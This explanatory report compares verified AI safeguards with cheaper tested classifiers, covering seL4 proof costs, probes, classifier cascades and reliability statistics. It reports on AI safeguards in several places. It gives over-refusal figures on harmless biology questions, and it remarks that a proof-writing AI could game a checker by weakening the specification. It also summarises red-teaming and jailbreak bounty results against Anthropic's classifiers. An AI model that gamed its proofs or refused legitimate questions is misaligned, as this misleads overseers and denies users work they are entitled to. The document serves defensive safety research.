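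The first proof also made later ones cheaper. Once the team had proved that the code followed the specification, any further property they proved of the much simpler specification also held for the code. The proofs about protecting data from unauthorised changes and disclosure added only $78 per line. So a supplier that already has a verified rule engine may be able to prove a new property for a fraction of V's price.

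Verification doesn't have to make a system slow. Passing a message between programs took 227 processor cycles in the verified kernel, about 21% more than the 188 cycles it took in the team's fastest unverified version.

### Guarantees about the outside world

The payment rule is easy to verify partly because it concerns only what the software does. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about what happens as a result, and call their approach Guaranteed Safe AI. It combines a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, a world model of how the AI system affects the world, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

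For the payment agent, a specification of this kind might require that the company lose no money to fraud. The world model would have to represent suppliers, fraudsters and how carefully managers read what they approve. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and to be conservative where possible.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification or the world model precisely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves acknowledge much of the difficulty with specifications. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice. They could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of an opaque model. People also disagree about whether some outcomes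 count as harm. A measurable substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a system optimises for the substitute.

A separate objection to the world model is that the world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough. One of the three replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that the guarantee can allow for the chance that the model is wrong. This is true, but for something as unpredictable as a conversation, the guarantee might become too weak to justify verification.

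Their second reply is that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must itself predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This shows at most that such a model could exist inside a powerful AI system, but a verifier needs one that people can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that more accurate models of human behaviour may be harder to understand. They suggest avoiding such predictions where possible and proving that the system is safe whatever people do, within stated limits. The payment proof takes this approach by assuming that the agent may request anything at any time.

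Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. A developer that trusts P's test scores also assumes something about its future users. This reply shows that tests have the same weakness, but not that a usable world model is affordable.

The disagreement matters much less for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues list several that need no elaborate specification or world model, such as ensuring that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. They also note that engineers can sometimes specify the safety of a whole system without specifying each part. For a self-driving car, engineers can define a collision without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

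Much the same is true of limits on what an AI agent may do through software, such as which accounts it may access and how much it may spend. Even these limits depend partly on the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have defeated some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Most of V's 40% coverage would have to come from harms that such limits can stop.

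### Verifying the neural network itself

If engineers could verify a neural network directly, a developer might be able to get a proof for a classifier like P and avoid the choice. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, usually local robustness, which means that no sufficiently small change to a given input alters the network's answer. For an image classifier, the specification might allow each pixel to become slightly lighter or darker and require the label to stay the same.

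A proof of this kind can cover far more cases than anyone could test. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 greyscale image may stay the same or move one step up or down in brightness, there are 3<sup>784</sup> versions of the image, or about 10<sup>374</sup>, and a proof covers them all. But it covers only small changes to one image, so each new image needs its own proof.

Scale is a serious obstacle to full verification. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that methods for proving local robustness were limited either in how many neurons they could handle or in how many input values they could let vary. It noted that traditional verification already struggles with conventional programs of several thousand lines, while modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. Two years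 later, *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, still described serious problems of scale.

Better algorithms and faster computers may extend these limits, but they won't provide a specification to verify against. Alur and colleagues observe that verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because such properties typically have no mathematical form. Even for images, small changes to each pixel are a poor model of rain, fog or a deliberate alteration to the scene. The problem seems worse for language. Adding just the word "not" can reverse a message's meaning, and two requests for the same dangerous information may have no words in common. To verify that a classifier catches every request of a certain kind, a developer would need a mathematical definition of that kind, and a conventional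 program using that definition might then replace the classifier.

Bensalem and colleagues also think that failures in machine learning are too easy to find for engineers to work with the idea that a model might have no faults. Engineers of safety-critical software sometimes do work with that idea, which is a reasonable hope for a small and carefully checked program. For machine learning, Bensalem and colleagues recommend statistical guarantees about how often a model fails. These depend on the test data resembling real use, which P's record already leaves in doubt.

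A verified safeguard for a large language model is therefore likely to be a conventional program that limits what the model can do. In the payment example, the language model may misread an invoice or follow a fraudster's instructions, but the verified program still blocks any large payment that lacks approval. The model's judgement about all other payments is unverified.

### What AI-written proofs could save

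AI could make proofs much cheaper, because an AI system that writes proofs doesn't have to be trustworthy if a separate proof checker examines its work. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even simple guarantees about software required highly specialised labour, and expected AI to take over much of it. They suggested training a system on mathematics and computer science and restricting it to working with a proof checker.

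The seL4 figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI could save. A similar kernel is forecast to take 8 person-years, about 2 for the kernel itself and 6 for verification. If AI did all the verification at no cost, the total would fall from $127 per line to about $32. Older automated provers, which use general-purpose solvers and no language model, have already reduced the labour for simpler systems. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* suggests that they may need about a fifth as much proof as manual methods, though it bases this on very few systems. It also reports that these provers can handle only fairly simple specifications.

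The estimate of $32 is too low because it leaves out the cost of writing the specification. Writing the main specification of seL4 took only about four months of one person's time, but trying to prove that the design met it led to some 300 changes to the specification and 200 to the design. About half of these changes corrected bugs. Each time a proof failed, someone had to decide whether the design or the specification was wrong. If an AI system is allowed to change both, it could complete the proof by weakening the specification, and the checker would accept the result.

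People would still have to read the specification, because no checker can determine whether it describes what the users want. The seL4 specification has 4,900 lines. The proofs contain about 165,000 handwritten lines, but people who trust the checker don't need to read those.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help here by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates give different results. For the payment rule, it might find that raising an approved $1,500 payment to $15,000 satisfies the original wording but would break a rule that ties each approval to an amount. The company would still have to decide which rule it wants and check that money can't leave by another route, since the proof assumes this regardless of who writes it.

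## What cheap safeguards cost and how well they have performed

A developer pays for most of a proof before anyone uses the safeguard, but pays for a classifier each time it runs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second language model about as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. Cheaper classifiers do less computing or run less often, so a developer might expect them to miss more.

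Constitutional Classifiers, a family of safeguards from the AI company Anthropic, are a good test of that expectation. Anthropic has published computing requirements, refusal rates and red-teaming results for several versions, and the computing requirements vary greatly.

### The 2025 system

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first generation. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Its rules on chemical weapons, for example, let the model explain the properties of household chemicals but not help scale up production of restricted ones. A language model then generated thousands of examples of each kind, and the team used them to train two classifiers. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the model's reply as it appears and can stop it partway through. If the policy changes,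 the team can edit the constitution and generate new examples, which should take much less work than curating them by hand.

The team first built a prototype and offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets detailed answers to forbidden questions across a whole subject. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but nobody obtained answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

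A later version was much more practical. It added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that this increase wasn't statistically significant. In automated tests, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. However, the 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the earlier, less practical version.

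In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration of a practical version for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that the demonstration was easier to defeat than a real service, because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough and the team didn't update the classifiers during the week. Both points are fair, but a real attacker would also have more than a week.

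### Judging whole exchanges

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the old design further in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found more weaknesses. Some arose because one classifier saw only the request and the other only the reply. They therefore tried a single classifier that judges the whole exchange. It reads the user's message first, then the reply in small batches as the model writes it, with the message still in context.

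The new system worked better but cost 50% more than the old pair of classifiers, because it used the larger model for everything, including reading replies, which a smaller model had done before. At that point, Anthropic's results fitted the expectation that better protection costs more.

### What a cascade costs

The next version was a cascade. A cheap first-stage classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a dearer second-stage classifier, which decides whether to block them. Let c₁ be the cost of running the first stage on one exchange, c₂ the cost of running the second, and p the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. Every exchange incurs the first cost and a share p incurs the second as well, so

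average cost per exchange = c₁ + p × c₂.

The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' cascade cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit, the cascade costs 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units on average, 57% less than running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433 = 77% of the total, which matches the reported figure.

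The cascade was 5.4 times cheaper to run than the single exchange classifier, but only part of this saving came from using two stages. By the formula, two stages should cut the cost by a factor of about 2.3. The newer second-stage model and more efficient software cut it by a factor of 3 even without a cascade. (The two factors multiply to 6.9 instead of 5.4, presumably because the inputs are rounded or the formula leaves out some overhead.) Developers comparing prices should therefore check how old they are, since a classifier's price can become outdated even if its function stays the same.

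A cascade also makes wrongful refusals easier to avoid. If the first stage flags a harmless exchange, the second stage normally clears it and the user notices nothing. The developer can therefore set the first stage to flag anything remotely suspicious.

The weakness of a cascade is that the second stage never receives what the first stage misses. If the first stage flags 90% of harmful exchanges and the second stops 90% of those it receives, the cascade stops only 81%. Replacing the second stage with a perfect classifier would raise this only to 90%. The developer can set the first stage to flag more traffic, and escalating 20% instead of 10% raises the average cost by only 23%, from 0.433 to 0.533. But someone has to choose the threshold using known examples. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's own red teaming.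 Future attacks may not resemble those examples, and the developer in the worked example has the same doubt about P.

### Why a probe costs almost nothing

The first stage made up 77% of the cost, so escalating fewer exchanges could save at most the other 23%. Larger savings required a cheaper first stage, so the team used a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it guards.

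Activations are the numbers a language model computes on the way to its answer. The model produces thousands of them in each of its layers for every token, which is a word or part of a word, and normally discards them after use. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. This takes little extra computation because the model has already done the harder work of interpreting the text.

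Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the cost with Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google. They count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it performs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 billion operations. The probe needs about 1/21,000 as many, even though this classifier is small.

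The probe's training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, when a harmful exchange may still look harmless. The team therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. It also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word would not flag an entire reply. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from red teaming, the probe did better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as well as its second. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

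In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a second stage, which averages the probe's score with that of a full classifier in nearly equal parts. The average works better than either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. With c₁ close to zero, the formula puts the computing required at 0.055, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade. This is a 7.9-fold reduction, and the team measured roughly 8-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computing for traffic to Claude Opus 4, one of its larger models.

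Some developers can't get this saving because a probe needs access to the model's activations, which a company using another firm's model over the internet usually doesn't have. A probe's weights are also specific to one model, so replacing the model probably means training and testing a new probe.

### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared the four designs by how often red teamers found a high-risk vulnerability. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if an attack got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

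| System | Model guarded | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
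| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The cost column sets the last generation's added computing at 100, so 3.5 means 3.5% of that added computing, not 3.5% of the computing needed to run the model. If the last generation added about 23.7% to the model's computing, as the 2025 version did, the production system would add about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's figure of 1%.

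The cheapest system had the lowest vulnerability rate and the most expensive came third, but this ranking is uncertain. The rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so their confidence intervals are wide. The systems also guarded different models, though the team argues that the classifiers matter more than the model behind them. Before testing the last two systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave participants the old questions and the grading criteria. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the later systems' low rates more impressive.

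Another change could have had the opposite effect. Participants in the later tests no longer used up credits when they queried the model, which may have encouraged them to send more careless attempts. That would lower the number of vulnerabilities per thousand attempts even if the safeguard were no better. Hours of effort may be a better measure. Red teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the production system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The only universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

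Experts working outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort, though nobody within the programme had found one. The result for the production system may therefore reflect who took part as much as how well the safeguard works. Anthropic also designed the safeguards, ran the programme and counted the results. Cunningham and colleagues published the study at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but reviewers can't check the results by rerunning the programme.

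None of these rates is the effectiveness used in the residual-loss formula. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't mean that the system stops 99.9995% of harmful cases, because most of those attempts were part of a search for a method that works. Once an attacker has found one, every later use of it may succeed.

Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025 as the baseline. Compared with the last generation in the table, the drop is about a third. The production system refused more traffic than the two-stage cascade (0.050% compared with 0.036%), so the last large reduction in computing may have left some users without an answer. However, the two figures come from different models and periods, and some of the refusals were presumably correct.

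### Google's probes

Work by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind is a useful check because it covers a different model and a different harm. They built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed. The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than a language model acting as the classifier. The team's chosen probe had an overall error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job.

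These overall figures understate the gap between the probe and the language model on some harmful prompts. The team's error measure counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, since nearly all real traffic is harmless. The probe missed 42% of a set of adversarial prompts generated by another AI model, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The probe did better on a collection of publicly known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% while Gemini missed 8.7%. Which one is better depends on the attacks a developer expects.

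A cascade again gave better value than either part alone. Having the probe pass only some prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error than using Gemini for every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the options the team compared. The team also says its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the safeguard.

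One result shows how a probe could pass its tests and then fail in use. A probe of an existing design, trained on short prompts, missed 10% of harmful short prompts but 88% of harmful prompts that were far longer. A redesigned probe, also trained only on short prompts, missed 9% of the short ones and 3% of the long ones. Both cost almost nothing to run, so a buyer who saw only the results for short prompts would have had no reason to prefer the redesigned probe. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but was 22 times more expensive.

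### Comparisons across developers

Both of these studies come from companies testing their own safeguards, whereas *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is an outside test by researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 biology questions written by experts. A model should refuse 398 of the questions when an ordinary user asks them and answer the other 144, many of which are harmless but close to a dangerous topic. The benchmark counts refusals by the model itself and by any filter around it.

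Refusal of the dangerous questions ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rates differed widely even between two Anthropic models, with Claude Opus 4 refusing just over 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 refusing 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute gaps like this to the stronger protections that Anthropic applies to its most capable models. Anthropic guarded Opus 4 with classifiers of the kind described above, which probably explain part of the difference, but the benchmark can't separate their effect from that of the model's training.

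The same results show that a refusal rate averaged over all traffic can understate how often some users are wrongly refused. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Most of the refusals concerned borderline topics rather than biology in general. A system like Sonnet 4.6 might therefore refuse a substantial share of legitimate questions from a biologist whose work is close to a dangerous topic, even with a refusal rate of only 0.05% across all traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. A developer whose customers are mainly scientists should measure wrongful refusals on those customers' questions.

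Stronger protection doesn't always have such large drawbacks. The team found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of dangerous questions in May 2026 and 73.5% on 2 July. None of the May refusals came from a filter outside the model, but almost all of the July refusals did. The model's results on harmless questions changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google's filter seems to have added a good deal of protection without making the model much less useful, although how much computing it uses is unknown.

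Over the same period, GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. Within weeks, a developer relying on the May results for GPT-5.5 would have been using a figure 15 points too high.

A model's rank is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which other models were tested. The newer *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model called Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous questions, the second-highest score among 13 models, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. If the scoring was comparable, every Claude Opus model in the larger study refused far more of the dangerous questions than Beam did.

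Each BioTIER question is a single, direct message in English, so it tests how a system responds to an attacker who doesn't try to get around its safeguards. A model can also score well overall but do poorly on a particular topic. One topic accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous questions that the four best models answered when they should have refused, and most of the 52 models answered every question on that topic.

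Other developers' models also limit how much harm any one developer's safeguard can prevent. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive models are freely available. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions. The benchmark doesn't measure whether those answers were accurate enough to be useful, so that count is an upper limit on what an attacker could learn.

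### Whether low price meant weak protection

Reducing computation apparently did not weaken Anthropic's classifiers. The production system used almost 98% less computation than the exchange classifier, and red teamers found vulnerabilities no more often. They found too few to establish that the production system is stronger, but the results give no sign that it is much weaker. The savings came from reusing computation the model had already done and from running the more compute-intensive classifier on only 5.5% of traffic. Neither change has to make the final judgement worse, provided that the probe escalates the harmful cases.

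A developer that saves money by using a smaller classifier will probably lose some protection. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks. Google's results suggest that relying on a probe alone may also be risky, since the probe missed twice as many of the hardest prompts as the language model did.

The figures in the four-system comparison cover only the computing needed to run each safeguard, not the staff, training data and red teaming that went into developing it. The red-teaming rewards were modest, at about $95,000 for the 2025 prototype, but Anthropic hasn't published a total development cost comparable to those in accounts of seL4's proof. A company starting from scratch would have to pay for much of this work itself, so the safeguard would cost it far more than 1% of its computing budget.

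In the worked example, P's $2m price is therefore poor evidence of whether P stops 70% or 20% of harmful cases. The developer would learn more by asking why P is cheap. If P runs a strong classifier on a well-chosen fraction of traffic, the developer should test how many harmful cases the first stage fails to escalate. If P is just a small classifier, it may stop closer to 20% of harmful cases, and the developer should focus on testing it with prompts unlike those in its training data.

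## How much confidence test results can support

A small test can give a rough idea of how effective a safeguard is. In the worked example, P stops either 70% or 20% of harmful cases. Suppose the developer tried P on 20 harmful cases drawn from real use. The chance that P would stop at least ten of them is about 98% if it is 70% effective and about 0.3% if it is 20% effective. The main difficulty is finding cases that represent real use. Showing that a safeguard almost never fails is harder still, because it takes an enormous number of tests even when the cases are representative.

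### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard misses a share p of harmful cases, and testers try n cases without seeing a miss. If the cases are independent and representative, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. To find the value of p at which its probability falls to 5%, set (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 and take logarithms:

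n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n independent, representative trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The 95% means that a safeguard with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the developer knew beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

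By this rule, a claim that a safeguard misses at most one case in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a miss. If one miss occurs, the claim needs about 47,000 trials. A claim of at most one failure in a billion hours needs three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Aircraft makers face requirements like that last one. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates. If a system had the maximum allowed chance of failing, one in a billion per ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. They also examined models that extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as testers fix its bugs. They applied one such model to six experimental programs and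 calculated that finding the last bug that mattered would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system gets one input a day in real use, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. Many AI safeguards are like this, since a classifier can process a year's worth of harmful requests in an afternoon. But someone also has to decide whether each verdict was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes much longer than running the test.

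Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that nobody could yet demonstrate very low failure rates for complex software before using it, and they restated this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Combining tests with other evidence allowed stronger claims, but these often fell short of those rates by several orders of magnitude. They denied others' claims that they had set a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

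### Starting from what the developer already believes

The rule of three doesn't use anything the developer knew before the test, but Bayesian updating does. The developer gives each possibility a prior probability, multiplies it by how likely the test result would be if that possibility were true, and rescales the products so that they add up to one.

P starts with an even chance of being 70% or 20% effective. If it stops one representative harmful case, the probability that it is the better version rises to

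(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 78%.

If P misses the case instead, the probability falls to 27%. The same calculation works for rare failures, but the answer can depend heavily on prior beliefs that nobody can state precisely. An assessor may be able to defend the claim that a failure rate is probably below some target but unable to say how likely each possible rate is.

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by asking for only a few beliefs. It considers every prior consistent with them and uses the least favourable one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The assessor wants to know whether it fails at most once in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 75% at exactly one in 100,000, the worst rate that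 this belief allows. It puts the other 25% just above one in 10,000, because a system that only slightly exceeds the limit is the hardest kind of bad system to detect. After n tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence is at least

0.75 × 0.99999<sup>n</sup> / (0.75 × 0.99999<sup>n</sup> + 0.25 × 0.9999<sup>n</sup>).

This formula assumes that the tests are independent. Correlated tests may give much less information. For example, the test prompts may all be easy in the same way, or a faulty grader may mark every answer as correct. Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands would then have a 99.99%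 chance of passing every test, no matter how many were run.

The table applies their method to the assessor above. The last column assumes a 5% prior probability that the tests are positively correlated.

| Tests without a failure | Least confidence, independent tests | Least confidence, 5% chance of correlated tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 85% |
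| 500,000 | nearly 100% | 9% |

In the last column, confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls, even though the system never fails a test. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 independent tests. If the tests were perfectly correlated, it would pass them all almost every time, so correlation becomes the more likely explanation. This is a worst case, and a real assessor would probably know enough to rule some of it out, but it is a good reason to inspect a test that a safeguard never fails.

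Salako and Zhao also found that a few isolated failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than no failures would. If every result had to match the first, a failure could not be followed by a long run of successes, so seeing that sequence shows that the test can distinguish a good result from a bad one.

Confidence doesn't collapse if the system might have no faults. Suppose the assessor's 75% is the probability that the system never fails. The minimum confidence then rises towards 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.05), or about 94%, as testing continues. This assumption might be reasonable for a simple verified rule engine, but never for a classifier.

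A prior is least favourable only for a particular claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated the lowest probability that software will handle its next m demands without failing. The prior that gives this minimum differs from the one that gives the least confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit. A supplier who shows that a prior is cautious for one claim therefore can't assume it is cautious for another.

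### What the red-teaming counts can show

The four classifier systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared had between one and 13 high-risk vulnerabilities each. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives an exact 95% interval for the rate. If the true rate were at the lower end of the interval, a count at least as high as the one observed would have a probability of 2.5%, and at the upper end the same would be true of a count at least as low.

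| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million | 95% interval per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

All four intervals overlap, and any rate between 10.0 and 20.5 lies inside all of them. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two systems are equally good, so a direct comparison of the first and last is useful. Together they had 14 vulnerabilities, and the production system received 22% of their combined attempts. If the two were equally vulnerable, the production system would have at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat stronger evidence of improvement. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and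 a result that favourable would occur about 4% of the time if nothing had changed. But choosing this grouping after seeing the results weakens that evidence.

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they treat every attempt as independent. Red teamers typically try many variations of one idea. If the safeguard blocks the idea for a general reason, all the variations fail, and a thousand failures may provide little more evidence than the first few. If the idea works, the next attempts build on it. Participants also differ in skill, so a thousand attempts by one person are much less informative than one attempt by each of a thousand people.

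Counting people may therefore be safer than counting attempts. None of the roughly 183 people who attacked Anthropic's 2025 prototype found a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, up to 1.6% of similar participants might still succeed. In the later public demonstration, four of 339 participants, or 1.2%, got past all eight questions. The versions and rules differed, so this doesn't properly test the bound, but it does show that several people could succeed soon after a test in which nobody did.

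### Failure rate or freedom from faults

Tests estimate how often a safeguard fails, while a proof supports a claim that it has no faults of a certain kind. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, showed how to compare the two by asking the same thing of both: how likely is the system to get through T demands without failing? If q is the probability that it has no faults, then

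P(no failure in T demands) = q + (1 − q) × P(no failure in T demands, if faulty).

This is at least q for every T. For a system that is certainly faulty and fails with probability f on each demand, it is (1 − f)<sup>T</sup>, which approaches zero as T grows.

A tested safeguard with a miss rate of 0.001 has a probability of 0.999<sup>n</sup> of handling n harmful demands without a miss. A verified safeguard with a 0.95 probability of being fault-free has at least a 0.95 probability of doing the same, for any n. The tested safeguard's probability drops below 0.95 between 51 demands (0.9503) and 52 (0.9493), and is 0.37 after 1,000. The comparison assumes that both face the same demands and that the tested miss rate is known exactly, which favours the tested safeguard.

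In Bertolino and Strigini's examples, a nuclear protection system might face 60 demands in its lifetime, so a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands gives it a 94% chance of never failing. A critical system in a fleet of 400 airliners might fly 3.6 million times, so even a failure rate of one in ten million flights gives it only a 70% chance of never failing. For such a fleet, modest confidence that the software has no dangerous faults is more useful than a very low measured failure rate.

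The comparison changes if each failure adds to the harm, instead of the first failure determining it. Suppose the verified safeguard stops nothing when it is faulty, as V does in the worked example. Its average miss rate is then 5%, compared with 0.1% for the tested one. Over 1,000 harmful demands, the verified safeguard would miss 50 on average and the tested one would miss 1. A developer trying to prevent a single catastrophe should prefer the verified safeguard if it expects more than 51 demands, while one trying to reduce the total of many small losses should prefer the tested one for any number of demands. P is much weaker than this tested safeguard. It misses at least 30% of cases, so V is more likely than P to stop every demand in any run that both cover.

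The weak point in the argument for V is the 95%. Bertolino and Strigini think that claims above 90% can be plausible for a very simple, carefully checked program, or when the claim concerns only a specific kind of failure and has a formal proof. To support the 95%, an assessor would want to know how often similar proofs had missed a defect. Bertolino and Strigini complained in 1998 that nobody was collecting such statistics, and Littlewood and Strigini made much the same complaint in 2011. Without those statistics, the 95% is a judgement, and the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found around three verified systems suggest that it could be optimistic.

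Ordinary tests are still useful for a verified safeguard, because the probability that it is fault-free doesn't indicate how badly it would behave if it had a fault. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. A single realistic test would have revealed it. If V's assumptions fail in a way that makes it useless, a few realistic tests of the running system should reveal that too.

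### Certifying a classifier's threshold

A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for blocking. Statistical tests can help with this choice. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tried three ways of using them on 47 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the models return a score between 0 and 1 without writing text. Four of the six datasets concerned harmful messages, attacks on a model's instructions or unsafe behaviour by agents, and the other two concerned filtering search results.

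The limit applied to the share of harmful items among those the classifier lets through. For search results, the corresponding error was discarding a relevant document. The simplest method treats the scores as accurate probabilities, so for a 5% limit it lets through everything that scores below 0.05. The next method tries different thresholds on a labelled sample and picks the most permissive one whose observed error rate is within the limit.

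The third method, Learn Then Test, requires statistical evidence. It goes through a list of thresholds in an order fixed beforehand. At each one, it counts the harmful items that would get through and calculates the probability of seeing that few or fewer if the true share were at the limit. If that probability is 10% or less, it certifies the threshold and moves to the next. Otherwise it stops. This keeps the probability of certifying any threshold that breaks the limit to at most 10%. If no threshold passes, the system blocks everything.

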